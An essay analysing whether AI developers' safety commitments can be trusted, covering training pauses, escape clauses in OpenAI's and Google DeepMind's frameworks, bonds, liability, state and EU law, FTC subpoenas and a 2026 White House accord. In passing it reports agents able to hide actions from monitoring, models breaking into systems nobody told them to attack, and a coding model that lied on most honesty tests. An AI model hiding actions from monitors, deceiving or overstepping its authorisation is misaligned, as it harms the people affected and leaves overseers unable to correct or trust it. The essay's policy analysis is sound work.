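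OpenAI announced that training had restarted three weeks after the fact. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So OpenAI itself decided when to stop training, what counted as repaired, and when to restart.

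OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to what most safety frameworks promise, because the company held back a finished product over a test result. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. It is using the time to put more technical staff on safety and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on making later models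 more capable.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training begins. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The post also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company released new versions of its two leading models on 9 November, ten days before it sold shares to the public.

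### What developers do when nobody makes them stop

Most of these stops were not required by any earlier promise, which is good evidence that the companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety. In the protection formula, h is the chance that a developer holds a model back when the safeguard is missing. For short stops after an obvious failure, h is clearly above zero.

But repairing a security flaw usually takes days or weeks, and a research problem can take much longer. Suppose engineers have a 50% chance of finishing a repair in any given week. The average wait is then 1/0.5, or two weeks. If researchers have a 2% chance of solving a problem in any given month, the average wait is 1/0.02, or 50 months, and the chance that they still haven't solved it after five years is

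0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

The longest stop with a stated length in the table lasted at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Even a four-month wait is weak evidence that a company would wait four years for a safeguard with no guarantee of getting it.

Most of the stops also followed a visible event, such as an intrusion that the victim noticed. A model that had learned to hide its aims would produce no such event, nor would one that could help someone build a weapon but had not yet done so.

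Developers have sometimes found a reason to go ahead even where a written policy did call for a safeguard. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's monitoring of the companies, gives several examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher). In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

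In February 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which on Gallagher's reading should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. On OpenAI's reading, then, the fallback could not take effect because it depended on a test that did not exist. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

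Amodei makes a much larger conditional promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would be the most important fallback if Anthropic kept to it. However, the promise depends on what the company itself believes, and commercial pressure discourages Anthropic from concluding that AI can't be built safely.

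### When a competitor lacks the safeguard

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, but their escape clauses differ in important ways.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

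Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, has no such steps. The company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. OpenAI can use its clause only after a particular event, whereas Google DeepMind can use its clause as long as there is no general agreement, which is already the case. Google DeepMind has also not promised to tell anyone when it uses the clause.

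OpenAI's terms are therefore better, mainly because employees and governments would at least learn from the announcement that a safeguard had been removed. Still, OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the requirement to stay ahead of the competitor allows it to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attacks and a reckless competitor's stop 20%, OpenAI could in principle go down to 21%, subject to its own judgement about overall risk.

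Both clauses rest on the idea that a second dangerous model adds little once the first is available. For misuse this is often right, since a person who wants weapons advice needs only one model that will give it. It is much weaker for models that cause harm by themselves. Suppose each inadequately controlled model has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. With two of them, the chance of at least one disaster is

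1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

The second model adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The incidents of 2026 were mostly of this kind, with models breaking into systems nobody had told them to attack. A developer that cites a competitor's carelessness to justify weaker controls on such a model adds nearly the full risk again. Neither clause makes this distinction explicitly, although OpenAI's test of overall risk would permit it.

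### Hostages, bonds and liability

A promise is easier to believe if the person making it has something to lose. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how companies protect themselves in long-term contracts, called such a stake a hostage in *Credible Commitments* (1983). His main example is a buyer who asks a supplier to build equipment that is useful only for that buyer's orders. The equipment costs k, and each order then costs v to produce. If the buyer can cancel freely, the supplier risks being left with useless equipment. So the buyer posts a hostage worth h, which it loses if it cancels, and agrees to pay v + k on delivery. It will take delivery whenever the product's value to it satisfies

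value − (v + k) > −h, or value > v + k − h

If the hostage (h) equals the seller's sunk spending on equipment (k), the buyer takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than the remaining cost of making it (v). This is efficient because the equipment has already been paid for. The hostage should therefore equal what the other side has sunk in reliance on the promise.

A good hostage is also worth much more to the giver than to the holder. Williamson's example is a king who must hand over one of two daughters he loves equally. He should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Likewise, a government that holds a developer's bond and may spend the money has a reason to find the developer at fault.

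An AI developer could post a bond with a neutral trustee and lose it only if it releases a dangerous model without the promised safeguard. An honest developer could then avoid any loss by waiting, even if the research never succeeds. The bond should not depend on having the safeguard ready by a certain date. If a developer would lose $1 billion for missing the date, and the research has a 30% chance of succeeding in time, the expected loss is $700 million however honest the developer is and however hard it tries, so it would do better to promise nothing or something easy.

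The second bond works only if it is larger than the gain from releasing the model, which could be many billions of dollars. It also needs someone other than the developer to decide whether the model is dangerous.

A large penalty can discourage honest reporting as well. Suppose a developer discovers that a safeguard has failed. It pays F if it reports the failure. If it hides the failure, there is a chance q that someone finds out, and it then pays F plus an extra X for the concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if

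F < q(F + X), or X > F(1 − q)/q

If a developer that hides a failure has a 20% chance of being caught, the extra penalty for concealment has to be more than four times the penalty for the failure itself to make reporting the better choice. A government that wants to hear about failures should therefore fine developers lightly for failures they report and save its heavy penalties for those they hide.

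Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, doesn't require a promise. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them and can choose how. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has suggested that developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, takes a similar view of rogue agents.

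However, a company can pay damages only out of what it owns, and only if someone affected is still alive to sue. Anthropic's stock market value was around $1.3 trillion in late November. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of harm, the company could lose at most 13% of that, so even a perfectly rational board would give the danger about an eighth of the weight it deserves.

Compulsory insurance would help a little. An insurer with its own money at stake might inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total. The reactors got built, but the public carried the risk beyond the first $60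 million.

### Laws that turn a published policy into a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

Under both the California and New York laws, the company writes the policy that it must follow. It can also change that policy, although California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises very little and keeps that promise therefore complies fully. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have set a required level of safety, if a loosely defined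 one, but the final law dropped it and follows California's approach.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion when its new scaling policy came out. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Even this modest legal weight seems to have changed what Anthropic was willing to make binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. She sees this as an effort to minimise commitments. Anthropic also had a reasonable motive, since a company would be foolish to put an experimental goal in a legal filing if it could be fined for missing it. But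 if every developer does the same, the law will hold companies to the documents in which they promise the least.

The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but she would have an expert body write the standards under government supervision, as with American accounting rules. Her comparison works best for safeguards that people already know how to build. An accountant can tell whether a company has recorded a sale correctly, but no expert body can yet both set a performance standard for detectors of hidden flaws and find a detector that meets it.

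The European Union goes further than the American states. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect those models adequately from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to proceed with a model only if it meets them. The Act's duties still apply, so a company could follow its own weak policy and still break the law. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

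This is closer to a legal level of safety, and it gives Europe a fallback that the developer doesn't control. But the Commission would still have to prove that a company's mitigation was inadequate, using the same ambiguous evaluations that developers have. That will be easiest when the company skipped a known precaution and hardest when the precaution hasn't been invented yet.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

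American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, whether or not they have signed a voluntary commitment. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people and matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them.

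How this applies to AI safety depends heavily on the company's wording. A company that says its filters cover all traffic, when they don't, has made a false statement of fact. A claim that its security can stop a certain kind of thief is also about the present, and investigators could ask what evidence the company had. Promises about the future are harder to challenge. OpenAI said in 2023 that its Superalignment goal was not guaranteed to succeed, so nobody could reasonably have taken the goal as a guarantee. Its pledge of 20% of its computing power was more definite, but the FTC would have to show that the pledge mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

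A developer that promised a safeguard as though it were certain, when its own engineers doubted that anyone could build it, may have lacked a reasonable basis for the promise. One that admitted the uncertainty is fairly safe legally. The law therefore rewards companies for being candid about what they can't yet do, but also for making vague promises.

The FTC's first action against a company usually ends in an order rather than a fine, but the company can be fined if it breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency found that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. So an AI developer could probably break one safety promise without paying much.

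In October 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported this in *Scoop*, and the FTC then confirmed it to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover marketing materials and privacy policies as well as incidents and safeguards. That scope suggests the agency is comparing what the companies claimed with what they did. It reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath. Subpoenas are demands for evidence and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

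Several states have sued OpenAI. Oregon is seeking $2 billion and accuses the company of lying to parents about how safe ChatGPT is, Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*. California's suit concerns the July attack. The state's attorney general argues that testing powerful models without enough protection is an unfair business practice and wants a court to forbid it, according to the Russian trade site Sostav, which relays a report by MediaPost. If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to stop such testing, even though no developer had promised to. These claims are untested, and a lawsuit that takes years will not delay a model due for release next month.

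### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has four layers. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The text is 308 words long, according to an Associated Press report on KSL.

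Each layer above the first sensibly checks the one below, but the companies promise only that someone will remedy any problems. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the four commitments, and none of them requires a company to hold back a model if the remedy doesn't exist. The accord therefore rests on the assumption that a safeguard can always be found.

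The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the flexibility of letting companies choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit may find flaws in a company's processes before anyone is hurt. The institute thinks the government still has a way to enforce the promises, because they are public and the FTC might punish a company that breaks them. But it also points out that nobody has defined "robust" controls, that new developers who haven't signed have no obligations, and that officials could impose almost any sanction, because the text sets no limits.

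David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that new generations of models now come out within weeks of one another. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the Biden-era commitments had at least contained specific guidelines for tests and reports. She thinks self-regulation has consistently failed.

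In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai focuses on the third layer. She notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a model or what makes an assessor independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the assessment, and still meet its commitments. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules, but her point is fair.

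The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and the White House announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance.

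Any of the companies could take these steps with existing staff and money, so outsiders will soon be able to see whether they have. The order is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check against. As the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

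### Making developers wait by default

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before frontier training continues. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for tighter rules on 30 November and cited their own pauses in support.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose safeguard is late can carry on unless someone establishes that its model is dangerous, so an ambiguous test lets it continue. If an accepted safety case were mandatory, the developer would have to stop after an ambiguous test, because no one would have established that the model is safe enough.

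Much would depend on who decides whether to accept the case. A developer that judges its own case will feel the same pressure Karnofsky described, this time to find the argument convincing. An outside body would have to choose how much confidence to demand. If a case has seven necessary components and there is 95% confidence in each, overall confidence is only 65% to 70%. A regulator that insisted on 95% overall might stop every leading developer for years, and Alaska's officials never seriously considered a sanction that severe. A regulator that accepted 65% would approve cases with about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

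Amodei proposes mandatory testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the premise that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei’s essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America’s lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

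A fixed wait is easier to check than a safety case, because an inspector with access to a company's records can count 90 days without judging whether an argument about AI is sound. But the wait ends after 90 days even if the safeguard is still not ready.
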